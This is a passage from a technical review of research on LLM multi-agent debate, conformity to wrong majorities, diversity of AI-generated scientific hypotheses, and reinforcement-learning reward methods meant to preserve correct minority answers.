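Logic puzzles gave a very different result. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used puzzles whose characters are knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) or spies (who may do either). Agents first assigned a role to every character, then discussed the characters one at a time. The vote's accuracy rose from 17.3% to 69.3% on four-character puzzles and from 3.3% to 36.0% on eight-character puzzles.

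Before the discussion, the average agent solved 35.3% of the four-character puzzles, twice as many as the vote did. This suggests that a stronger agent often solved the puzzle alone but was outvoted, and that its answer then spread through discussion. The martingale result doesn't rule this out, since peers who know more can raise an agent's average accuracy. But the agents also got a second, more detailed look at each character. Wu and colleagues varied six features of the debate, but none of these comparisons gave agents the second look without the peers.

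### What happens to a correct minority

Wu and colleagues sorted agents by whether they began a round in the majority or the minority, and whether they were right. Agents in a correct majority ended the round right more than 97% of the time. Agents in a wrong majority usually stayed wrong: Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 3.6% in one team. These agents already shared the majority's error, so the figures don't measure how often correct dissenters gave up. Agents in a correct minority kept the right answer more often than agents in a wrong minority switched to it.

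The agents rarely reversed a wrong majority, but these reversals had the strongest positive association with a puzzle's final accuracy. The final share of roles correct was also 8.5 points higher on puzzles where the agents began without a clear majority, after adjustment for initial accuracy, puzzle size and other factors. Initial disagreement therefore seems to have been useful.

To separate useful revisions from mere deference, Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate how sound the arguments were. When agents followed arguments with high ratings, they ended up right over 90% of the time. Otherwise, most were right less than 55% of the time. The comparison is partly circular, because a rater that can solve the puzzle will tend to give correct arguments higher ratings.

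Code review provides stronger evidence that debate can remove disagreement without correcting errors. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different companies judge whether programs were correct, first alone and then in three rounds of debate. A full set of tests determined whether each program was actually correct. The figures below cover the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round.

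| Round | Unanimous panels | Panel accuracy | Wrong verdicts | Unanimous wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.5% | 91.8% | 24 | 8 |
| After one round | 95.2% | 92.4% | 22 | not given |
| After three rounds | 99.3% | 92.4% | 22 | 22 |

Debate corrected two of the panel's 24 wrong verdicts and made no correct verdict wrong. But it also removed a useful warning of error. The panel had initially split on 16 of the 24, and after debate it was unanimous on all 22 that were still wrong.

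Shu also tested whether an outside check could still change the verdict, by replacing one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. Replacing one vote can change the verdict only if the panel is split four to three. Before debate, the replacement changed the verdict in 8 of 2,037 trials, always correctly, and after debate it never did. The lost benefit was small, since the eight changes involved only two programs. Losing the warning from split votes matters more, because anyone deciding which programs to examine would have relied on it.

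Peer pressure explains less of this convergence than it seems to. Shu repeated the first round under different conditions and compared 280 programs that had readable verdicts under every condition.

| What the judges received before voting again | Unanimous panels |
|---|---|
| (Initial vote) | 43.2% |
| A request to look again, with no peer verdicts | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
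| Their peers' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| Real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Simply asking the judges to look again produced about four-fifths of the increase, and the peers' arguments added only 4.3 points beyond the effect of their verdicts alone. Peers did influence which way judges switched. In the real debate, 96.3% of changed votes moved toward the majority the judges were shown, compared with 89.5% when the verdicts were random.

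The fixed set of 291 programs leaves out many difficult cases. More than half of the original 600 were dropped because at least one judge gave an unreadable response. The panel was closely split on 28.5% of the dropped programs, compared with 3.4% of those that remained, so the results may not hold for the questions where a minority matters most.

### What agents still represent after switching

An agent that adopts the majority's answer may have changed its internal representation of the question or only its output. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tried to distinguish these cases using the internal states of four open models. They registered their hypotheses and the layers they would examine before collecting each model's test data.

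Ni and Zou used questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, a model must first identify Spain. Each model answered alone, and Ni and Zou kept only the questions it got right. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Nobody mentioned Spain or Italy, so any trace of Spain had to come from the model's own processing.

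They looked for that trace with the Jacobian lens, which converts a layer's internal state into a ranking of the tokens it makes the model likely to produce. The score is how often the original premise (here, Spain) ranks in the top 100, minus the same rate for an unrelated control. A score of zero means the premise appears there no more often than the control. They ran the test with the agent's earlier answer visible in the transcript and with it hidden.

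| Model | Switched, answer visible | Switched, answer hidden | Premise score after switching, visible | Premise score after switching, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Agents that switched answers still represented the original premise clearly in three of the four models when the answer was visible, and in all four when it was hidden. They also represented the premise behind their peers' answer more strongly than agents that had only heard that answer mentioned, though the difference was negligible for Llama.

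This is not evidence that the agent privately believed its first answer, because the question mentions the Sagrada Família, and reading that name may be enough to activate the concept of Spain. Ni and Zou also distinguish between representing a premise and believing it. A low score is hard to interpret too, because scores dropped close to zero in three models when a coordinator simply told agents what to answer.

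The premise could still affect the answer in some models. When Ni and Zou added the premise's direction to the internal state of agents that had switched, the original answer became the most likely one in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated premise. The intervention had no clear effect in Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou chose the best intervention strength after seeing the results.

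In unscripted debates among copies of the same model, a first-round vote based on the agents' internal states, as read with the Jacobian lens, was slightly less accurate than a vote on their stated answers. This was true for all four models. The lens may help detect a suppressed alternative, but developers can't yet use it to tell when that alternative is right.

### When switching is reasonable

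Ni and Zou modelled their scripted peers on the actors in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines while the actors, who made up the rest of the group, all chose the same wrong line. The participants could see the right answer, but a model answering a hard question often has much weaker evidence, in which case its peers' answers can be informative.

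Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time on two-option questions, and three independent peers, equally accurate, all give the other answer. The odds that the agent is right are

$$\frac{0.7\times0.3^3}{0.3\times0.7^3}=\left(\frac{3}{7}\right)^2\approx0.18,$$

or a probability of about 16%, so it should switch. If the three peers always make the same mistakes, they count as one, and the probability is 50%. If the agent's own accuracy on such questions is 99%, it should keep its answer even against three independent peers, because it is still about 89% likely to be right.

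A high rate of switching is therefore not a fault in itself. Every switch in Ni and Zou's main test counts as an error because the scripted peers are always wrong, but the agent has no way of knowing that. Judges likewise had no way of knowing that Shu's verdicts were random, and most would have had reason to trust them if they had been real. Agents should give less weight to peers that share their sources of error, and to agreement produced by earlier switching.

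An agent that sensibly adopts another's answer can still hurt the group, because the final vote then counts the same evidence twice. An outside reader therefore learns less from seven matching answers after discussion than before it.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, use two rates to separate beneficial from harmful switching, which a single agreement rate would combine. The beneficial correction rate measures how often minority agents with a wrong answer adopt a correct majority answer, and the harmful conformity rate measures how often minority agents with a correct answer adopt a wrong majority answer.

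### Protecting the minority in a discussion

Shu's results support running any outside check before the agents see one another's answers or even reconsider their own. Two other methods intervene later, one after the final vote and one during the discussion.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when to overturn the majority vote. Three agents, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, debated each of 1,754 questions for two rounds and still split two to one on 686 (39.1%). Disagreement persisted far more often than in Shu's panels, perhaps because each agent had a different role and one was told to resist conformity. The lone agent was right in 175 of the splits (25.5%). If the minority were right equally often in MACA's debates, about a quarter of the questions that produced preference pairs would train the model against a correct response.

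Minority Sentinel gives a small classifier 22 features of each split debate, such as how often agents changed position, whether the minority added new arguments, and how GPT-4o rated each side's reasoning. The classifier estimates the chance that the minority is right and overturns the vote only when that chance is above a high threshold.

| Rule for split votes | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in overall accuracy |
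|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| Let GPT-4o read the debate and decide | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The classifier recovers 39 of the 175 correct minority answers. GPT-4o recovers 70 but does more harm than good. He et al. chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they scored, which makes the gain look larger. The best single threshold for all benchmarks gave a gain of 1.1 points.

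The 511 wrong reversals probably include questions on which both sides were wrong. If the majority had been right on all 511, the reported overall accuracy would imply that unanimous votes were right only about 74% of the time, no more often than split ones. Siding with the minority therefore probably loses fewer correct answers than the table suggests.

DEAR, a method by Wu, Song and colleagues, measures after each round how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. One small controller then selects which peers' responses each agent will see next, and another adjusts how randomly each agent samples its next response. Reinforcement learning trains both controllers on whether the final answer is correct, without changing the language models.

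The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks, with the number of tokens per question in brackets.

| Model | Subject | Plain vote | Ordinary debate | DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 65.2% (4,500) | 65.3% (33,500) | 72.3% (10,900) |
| Qwen3-8B | Other questions | 68.2% (3,000) | 65.5% (24,300) | 73.7% (7,600) |
| GPT-4o mini | Mathematics | 55.5% (2,000) | 56.9% (22,200) | 65.1% (11,100) |
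| GPT-4o mini | Other questions | 68.9% (1,700) | 69.6% (19,500) | 75.0% (8,400) |

Ordinary debate was at most 1.4 points better than a plain vote, and once 2.7 points worse, while using seven to twelve times as many tokens. This is consistent with Choi and colleagues' argument. DEAR improved on both, including on benchmarks it hadn't trained on. With Qwen3-8B, controllers trained only on GSM8K raised accuracy on a harder version of that benchmark from 61.5% under ordinary debate to 73.5%.

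The comparison favours DEAR because its controllers learned from correct answers, which a plain vote and ordinary debate don't need. Minority Sentinel also needs correct answers to train its classifier. A developer who uses consensus because there is no answer key would have to obtain one for some questions and rely on the learned rule for the rest.

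## Unconventional hypotheses in exploration and science

Minority Sentinel and DEAR use questions with known answers to learn when to protect a minority view. A scientist deciding whether to pursue an unpopular hypothesis has no known answer to check against, and the experiment that would settle it may take years. Philosophers and economists have built simple models of when such a hypothesis deserves some of a community's effort.

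### What one more researcher adds

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a community may need some of its members to work on a theory that most of them consider less likely. Suppose ten researchers are trying to solve a problem, and exactly one of two methods can work. Method A is the right one with probability 70% and method B with probability 30%. Each researcher who uses the right method has an independent 40% chance of solving the problem. If n of them use A, the chance that somebody solves it is

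$$0.7\,(1-0.6^{\,n})+0.3\,(1-0.6^{\,10-n}).$$

If all ten researchers use method A, the likelier one, the community's chance of success is 69.6%. The chance peaks at 92.8% when six use A and four use method B. The tenth researcher on A adds only 0.3 percentage points, while the first on B adds 12, even though B is probably wrong.

Kitcher also argued that ambition can help divide the work. Suppose the credit for a solution goes to a randomly chosen researcher who used the right method. If all ten use A, each has a 7% chance of the credit, while anyone who switches to B alone has a 12% chance. Researchers would keep switching until eight used A and two used B, which gives the community an 88.0% chance of success. Ten researchers who cared only about backing the likelier method would do worse.

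### One unlucky result

In Kitcher's model, everyone knows the odds. Researchers usually have to estimate them from a few trials, and a good method can start badly.

Suppose an old method is known to succeed 50% of the time, and a new one succeeds 60% of the time, but nobody knows this yet. In five trials, the new method has a 31.7% chance of succeeding at most twice. A community that follows a single result like this will drop the better method.

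In this case, five groups run five trials each. The table compares four ways of deciding whether to drop a method. In each, a method is dropped if it succeeds in fewer than half of the trials considered. The last column repeats the calculation for a new method that is worse than the old one and succeeds only 40% of the time.

| How the groups decide | Everyone drops the 60% method | Someone keeps the 40% method |
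|---|---|---|
| All follow one group's result | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| All follow a vote on the five groups' conclusions | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| All follow the pooled results of 25 trials | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| Each follows its own result | 0.3% | 85.2% |

Pooling the trials works better than voting on the conclusions, because a vote treats two successes out of five the same as none. Independent groups almost never lose the better method entirely, but they usually keep using a worse one too.

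A group that wrongly keeps the new method goes on collecting results and can discover its error. If every group wrongly drops the method, nobody collects the results that would reveal the mistake, so it becomes permanent.

Frequent reconsideration makes this worse. A researcher might think the new method's success rate is either 60% or 40%, with even odds. Each success multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. If the true rate is 60%, but she reconsiders after every trial and quits once the odds fall below even, she has a two-in-three chance (0.4/0.6) of eventually abandoning the better method. If she starts out 80% confident, failures must outnumber successes by four before she quits, and the probability drops to (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. Some stubbornness therefore makes her less likely to abandon the better method, provided she keeps testing it.

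### Does less communication help?

In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a model of this kind to study whole communities. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the model using doctors who choose between an old drug with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Economists call this choice a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. In each round, every doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is better, then uses Bayes' rule to update her belief based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.

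Zollman compared a complete network of doctors, in which everyone sees everyone's results, with sparser ones such as a ring, in which each doctor sees only two neighbours' results. Doctors in the complete network agreed faster, but those in the ring were more likely to settle on the better drug. When everyone sees an unlucky run of results at once, they can all stop using the new drug, whereas in a ring some doctors never see those results and go on testing it.

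*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) uses the history of stomach ulcers to illustrate the danger of abandoning a hypothesis too early. In 1954, a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria living in the stomach lining, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and were right. Zollman showed that a community can preserve diversity either by limiting what its members learn from one another or by giving them strong initial beliefs. Doing both keeps the community divided indefinitely, so it never settles on the better theory.

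Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 model with more varied settings and found that sparse communication helps only within a narrow range. Zollman had set the success rates at 50% and 50.1%. With ten doctors and 1,000 trials per doctor in each round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better drug succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage was also smaller in larger communities. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better drug in 100% of runs and the complete network in 99.12%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to reach agreement, compared with 20 for the complete network.

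Sparse communication therefore helps when evidence is scarce, whether because there are few researchers, the samples are small or the theories are nearly equal. The five-trial example is one such case. If each group ran 100 trials, the 60% method would have less than a 2% chance of succeeding in fewer than half of them.

Even where evidence is scarce, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer alternatives to withholding it from researchers. A community can include members who keep testing a less promising theory, or it can require more data before anyone rejects a theory. Both approaches let researchers use all the available results. A later model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman supports this view. Its agents sometimes try the option they think is worse, and when they do so often enough, the complete network does better than the ring. Rosenstock and colleagues found that this difference, too, fades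 when the better option is easier to identify. They accept that all these models need some temporary diversity of belief, but doubt that limiting communication is generally a good way to get it.

What a group concludes also depends on whether its members share their evidence. They share raw results in the bandit models, but see only one another's conclusions in the models of information cascades that Zollman (2025) reviews in *Beliefs and Social Networks*. In one example, each person draws three marbles from a bag and announces whether red or blue is more common in it. If the first person announces red, she drew at least two reds. A second person who drew two blues and one red should then announce red as well, because the six marbles together are either evenly split or mostly red. The others never learn that he drew mostly blue, so even a group of perfectly rational people can end up unanimous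 and wrong. A majority label similarly records which answer won and leaves out the reasons for the others.

James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) models how the speed of learning affects what an organisation knows. March called the search for new possibilities exploration and the use of what already works exploitation. In his model, the members of an organisation hold beliefs about a reality they can't observe directly. They gradually adopt the organisation's official beliefs, which March called its code, while the organisation revises the code to reflect the beliefs of members who are more accurate than it is. The organisation ends up knowing more when its members learn slowly, because members who adopt the code quickly give up correct minority beliefs before the organisation can add them to the code.

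Language models could play a role like the code's, since they learn from what scientists write and scientists who ask them for ideas learn from them in turn. Scientists who all consult similar models could lose some of their independence even if they never spoke to one another. The loss would depend on how similar the models' suggestions are and whether scientists follow them.

### The case that training narrows the hypotheses

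Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that preference training narrows the range of hypotheses a model proposes. In their account, the model first learns the field's consensus from published papers, which mostly report successes and leave out failed experiments. The people who rate its responses know the same literature and tend to prefer familiar ideas, which pushes the model further toward that consensus. Adding agents that criticise and rank hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because they can only choose among the ideas the model still produces.

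Their running example is the search for solid electrolytes, which could replace the liquid electrolytes in lithium batteries. They worry that models will keep suggesting well-studied families of materials, such as garnets like LLZO, and neglect less familiar chemistry.

The formula for preference training shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 10% of a model's suggestions are unfamiliar materials, and 60% of raters prefer a familiar suggestion to an unfamiliar one. At β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a familiar suggestion by 57.7, and the unfamiliar share falls to 0.2%. Fifty samples would then have a 9% chance of including an unfamiliar material, compared with 99.5% before training.

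But these numbers are based on the assumption that people rated suggestions for electrolytes. If the raters mostly judged emails, summaries and everyday advice, the effect on electrolyte suggestions depends on how far their preference for the familiar generalises. Bisht and colleagues also say that Kirk and colleagues' comparison of RLHF with imitation showed that preference training shrinks variety toward the raters' consensus. But that experiment measured how much responses varied, not how close they came to what the raters believed.

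In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) object to fitting a model to observed human behaviour before deployment, as RLHF and DPO do. They argue that people notice and value only some of nature's structure, so a model fitted to human preferences may miss the rest. More data of the same kind can't correct this, because every rater is human. They recommend aligning models with explicit principles instead, or correcting them after training.

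The main case study compares two methods of choosing words when generating ordinary text with GPT2-XL, an old language model. The first did better on a measure of similarity to human writing, and the second on a measure that combines coherence with lack of repetition. Human judges preferred the second method's text, by 66% to 34% for coherence and 59% to 41% for fluency. This result is a reason to doubt the similarity measure, but it provides no evidence about scientific hypotheses, and it relies on human preferences to decide which text is better.

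Rodemann and colleagues also point to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games and became stronger than a predecessor trained on them. The comparison supports their claim that imitating people can limit a system's performance. However, AlphaGo Zero could learn from the result of each game, and few scientific hypotheses can be checked so easily. Even before preference training, a language model has learned from human text, so in this respect it resembles the weaker program.

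*Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, a survey by Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), contrasts an aligned model's response with a base model's response to a request for a completely new programming paradigm. The aligned model suggests a mixture of existing paradigms, while the base model suggests programs that evolve like neural tissue. The contrast is not evidence of how such models behave, because the survey labels the base model's response hypothetical and explains that such scenarios are synthetic illustrations.

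### How similar are the hypotheses?

Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the text of 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology, and asked for one new, testable hypothesis that went beyond each paper. For comparison, they also asked the models to work out each paper's original hypothesis from a summary of its experiments, a task where similar answers are desirable. Each model answered ten times per paper on each task, which produced 24,480 hypotheses in total.

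Bisht and colleagues compared the hypotheses as vectors of meaning. The table gives the average cosine similarity between hypotheses for the same paper.

| Hypotheses compared | Materials, original | Materials, new | Biology, original | Biology, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| From different models by one company | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| From models by different companies | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

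New hypotheses from different companies' models were nearly as similar to each other as repeated answers from one model. New hypotheses about different papers were much less similar, at 0.39 for materials and 0.30 for biology, so the measure distinguishes between subjects.

Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of hypotheses contained, using the Vendi score:

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big),$$

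where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, divided by the number of hypotheses. Ten identical hypotheses score 1, and ten with no similarity at all score 10. For materials science, ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9, and one from each of ten models scored 3.6. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored 6.5. For biology, the scores were 2.6, 3.1 and 7.4.

The score mostly reflects the average similarity. If every pair among ten hypotheses had a similarity of 0.72, the score would be 3.1, and at 0.64 it would be 3.8, both close to the reported figures. The two measures therefore shouldn't count as separate evidence. Both indicate that asking ten models instead of one adds little variety.

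The experiment can't separate the effect of preference training from that of learning from the same literature, because all 12 models had already been through post-training. It also has no human comparison. Ten scientists asked for a one-sentence extension of the same paper might also write quite similar hypotheses, since these would share the paper's subject and much of its vocabulary. Finally, similarity doesn't measure how unconventional the hypotheses are, because ten versions of one hypothesis can all contradict the field.

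The experiment follows *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern across many kinds of open-ended questions. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most were variations on time as a river or a weaver. In *NoveltyBench* (2025), 20 models produced less varied answers than human writers, and larger models were often less varied than smaller ones of the same family. Neither study tested models on scientific hypotheses, and comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of training.

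In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a Claude model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic in language processing and found that only about 200 were distinct. Yet when experts compared the best of the model's ideas with ideas written by other researchers, without knowing which were which, they rated the model's as more novel. A model can therefore repeat itself most of the time and still produce some unusual ideas. However, the experts rated the ideas before anyone had carried them out. In a follow-up, researchers carried out ideas of both kinds, and once reviewers could see the results, ratings fell more for the model's ideas than for the researchers', which closed the gap.

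Bisht and colleagues cite another comparison with people, on a test that asks for words with unrelated meanings. Leading models scored below the average of the top half of human participants, though they may still have scored above the average of all participants.

Bisht and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues' 2026 analysis of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63% as AI use spread. Bisht and colleagues attribute this narrowing to AI's need for plentiful data, which draws researchers toward established problems. That could happen even if the models' own suggestions were perfectly varied.

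### Before and after training

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) compares base models with versions trained by RLHF. The trained models' outputs fell into distinct clusters of meaning, while the base models' outputs ranged more widely. The practical part of the study used customer profiles and product reviews, so it supports the general idea that RLHF can narrow a model's outputs but doesn't measure the effect on science.

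*Sparks of Science* (2025) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter Llama models on structured descriptions of published research to generate scientific hypotheses. The standard model's score for agreement with experts' ideas rose from 0.28 to 0.67. The other model had already been trained on a reasoning model's solutions, and its score for how distinct its ideas were fell from 0.71 to 0.63. An LLM judge considered the fine-tuned models' ideas more feasible in 74% to 86% of comparisons, but somewhat less novel. The loss of variety was modest and came from imitating papers, without any reward for agreement.

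Training can also widen the range of ideas if the reward favours it. White and Jauhar (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, used reinforcement learning to reward creativity in a model's actions, reasoning and final proposals. The trained system covered a 27.8% wider range of research directions and a 14.9% wider range of contribution types than the starting model, and its predicted originality rose by up to 66.2 points. Predictions of originality are weaker evidence than experiments, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning need not narrow a model's hypotheses.

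The bandit models also require agents to respond to evidence, not just produce unusual hypotheses. Zollman's stubborn doctors keep testing the new drug but eventually give it up if the results are bad enough. Bisht and colleagues cite more than 25,000 runs of scientific agents, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. An agent like this may hold on to an unconventional hypothesis whether or not the evidence supports it.

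### Discoveries by trained models

The most direct evidence against a severe loss comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties with complex multiplication, a class of geometric objects. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. This rules out gaps in the argument, but mathematicians must still confirm that the formal statement matches the claimed theorem. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors.

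If even a fraction of these results are both new and correct, and this model went through the usual post-training, then post-training hasn't stopped models from finding mathematics that people had missed. But we can't tell from the manuscripts which abilities, if any, the model lost in training, because they come from the finished model and nobody knows which problems an earlier checkpoint would have solved with the same amount of computation. The dispute over pass@k is about the same question, except that the problems here had no known answer.

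The results also don't contradict Bisht and colleagues, who exempt mathematics from their argument. A proof checker can accept or reject an attempt within seconds, so a model can fail thousands of times for each success. Synthesising a new electrolyte can take months, and someone must then interpret the measurements. A laboratory that can test only five hypotheses needs a good one among those five, so a fall in the probability of a good hypothesis from 10% to 0.2% would matter far more there than in mathematics.

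Some counter-evidence also comes from natural science. Shahhosseini and colleagues describe how Google's AI co-scientist, a system of several cooperating agents, proposed a mechanism of gene transfer between bacteria that researchers had discovered but not yet published. A trained system can therefore reach at least one hypothesis that wasn't in the public literature. But a single success reported afterward doesn't show how often the system misses such hypotheses.

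Neither side has compared the same model before and after preference training on scientific questions that were later settled. Such a test would use questions answered only after the model's training data ended, and would count how often each version proposed the correct hypothesis, especially where most experts had expected another. If preference training cut that hypothesis from 2% of responses to 0.2%, 500 samples from each version would contain about ten instances before preference training and one after. Researchers would also have to discard incoherent responses, because base models follow instructions poorly and their responses can look varied just because they are off topic.

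## Training methods that protect minority answers

Some of the training methods developers have proposed use evidence other than the majority vote to judge which answer is right. Others keep the model likely to give several different answers, without checking which is right, so they protect errors along with good minority answers and may lower accuracy when the model gets only one try.

### Checking the majority answer with a proof

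JURY-RL, by Chen and colleagues, trains a model on mathematics problems without an answer key. Each problem goes through four steps.

1. The model writes eight solutions, and a program finds the most common answer.
2. Other software translates the problem and that answer into Lean and searches for a proof.
3. If Lean accepts a proof, solutions with that answer earn 1 and the others earn 0.
4. If the search finds no proof, every solution gets a fallback reward.

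Checking only the majority answer to each problem saves computation, but the software never tries to prove a minority answer. If the search fails, either the majority answer is wrong or the software couldn't prove it, so the failure doesn't show which answer is right.

The fallback exists because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every reward is equal. Let v be the majority's share of the votes. For a solution with a minority answer, let z be the share of the other minority solutions that have the same answer, and let z̄ be the average of z over all minority solutions. The fallback reward is

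$$r_{\text{minority}}=v(z-\bar z)+cv^2,\qquad r_{\text{majority}}=-cv+cv^2,$$

where c sets the penalty on the majority. Chen and colleagues use c = 0.01. Suppose that five solutions give A, two give B and one gives C, and the search finds no proof of A.

| Answer | Solutions | z | Fallback reward | GRPO score | GRPO score under a plain majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | | −0.002 | −0.03 | +0.77 |
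| B | 2 | 0.5 | +0.108 | +1.20 | −1.29 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −0.204 | −2.26 | −1.29 |

In this case, the fallback amounts to a second vote among the minority solutions. It helps B, barely affects the unproved majority, and penalises C more heavily than a plain majority vote would, even if C is right.

If all three minority solutions had given B, their rewards would have been tiny, at +0.004 against −0.002 for A. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns these into scores of +1.29 and −0.77, the same scores an answer key would give if B were right. That is a large update to base on a failed proof search. On the training problems, the proof pipeline accepted 88.0% of right answers, so some right majorities are penalised in this way. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to the steps before the proof check, such as the translation into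 Lean. A language model acting as judge accepted more of the right answers (96.1%), but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were right.

The table gives average single-sample accuracy over nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming and other skills.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 32.64% | 30.92% | 41.42% |
| Proof, with the fallback above | 35.40% | 31.85% | 43.90% |
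| Proof, otherwise no reward | 33.48% | 30.63% | 43.23% |
| Proof, otherwise reward the majority | 28.26% | 30.55% | 34.16% |
| True labels | 35.56% | 31.53% | 43.90% |

JURY-RL performs about as well as training on true labels. But the first and fourth rows should describe the same method, since a reward that goes to the majority answer with or without a proof is a majority-vote reward. Their scores differ by 4.4 and 7.3 points on the two Qwen models. Unless the implementations differ in some other way, these gaps reflect variation between training runs, and they are larger than the fallback's advantage of 0.7 to 1.9 points over giving no reward. The evidence for the fallback itself is therefore weak.

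The evidence on variety is somewhat better. Given 4 to 16 attempts per mathematics problem, models trained with JURY-RL solved 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points more of the problems than models trained on true labels. During training of Qwen3-1.7B, the number of distinct answers per problem stayed high with JURY-RL but soon fell to about one with a plain majority vote.

### Asking a different voter

Most subjects have no proof checker, so some methods use a second opinion instead. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gets one from an altered copy of the model.

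1. The model writes 16 solutions.
2. A copy of the model takes one training step that lowers the probability of the tokens it was most confident about. The loss for a token with probability p is −log(1 − p), which is largest when p is close to 1.
3. The altered copy writes 16 more solutions, and the program then discards the copy.
4. The program labels as correct the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares, s₀ and s₁:

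$$S(a)=\frac{2\,s_0(a)\,s_1(a)}{s_0(a)+s_1(a)}.$$

Suppose answer A gets 60% of the first vote and 20% of the second, while B gets 30% and 35%. The harmonic mean of the two shares is 0.30 for A and 0.32 for B, so B becomes the label. The harmonic mean never exceeds twice the smaller share, so an answer needs support in both votes to win. Solutions that reach B earn a reward of 1, those that reach A, the original majority answer, earn 0.5, and the rest earn 0.

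Du and colleagues prove that this vote finds the right answer where a plain vote fails, but they assume that the unlearning step suppresses the wrong majority answer far more than the right one. The step lowers the probability of tokens the model is confident in, whether they are right or wrong, so if A had been the right answer in the example, the second vote would have replaced a correct label with a wrong one. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when both votes share the same bias.

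Single-sample accuracy, averaged over eight benchmarks, was 0.7 to 3.6 points higher than with TTRL on three models. The new way of choosing labels accounts for little of this gain. When Du and colleagues restored the ordinary vote and kept everything else, the average on five benchmarks fell only from 56.3% to 56.0%. Removing the half reward for the original majority lowered it to 55.4%, and always training on the altered copy's solutions lowered it to 53.4%. Making the unlearning step about three times larger lowered it to 50.5%. The method needs twice as many samples as a 16-sample vote.

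A separate model offers a more independent opinion. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, train two models side by side and reward each for matching the other's majority answer. In their simplified analysis, a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the models give the right one with probabilities p_A and p_B. Model A then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_A}{dt}=q(p_A)\,\big(2V(p_B)-1\big),$$

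where V(p_B) is the chance that B's majority vote is right, and q is always positive. Whether A improves depends entirely on whether B's vote is right more than half the time, and the same holds in reverse. Yang and colleagues prove that both models end up right if p_A + p_B is greater than 1 and both end up wrong if it is less than 1.

| A starts right | B starts right | Each trained on its own votes | Each trained on the other's votes |
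|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | A right, B wrong | Both right |
| 70% | 20% | A right, B wrong | Both wrong |
| 45% | 45% | Both wrong | Both wrong |

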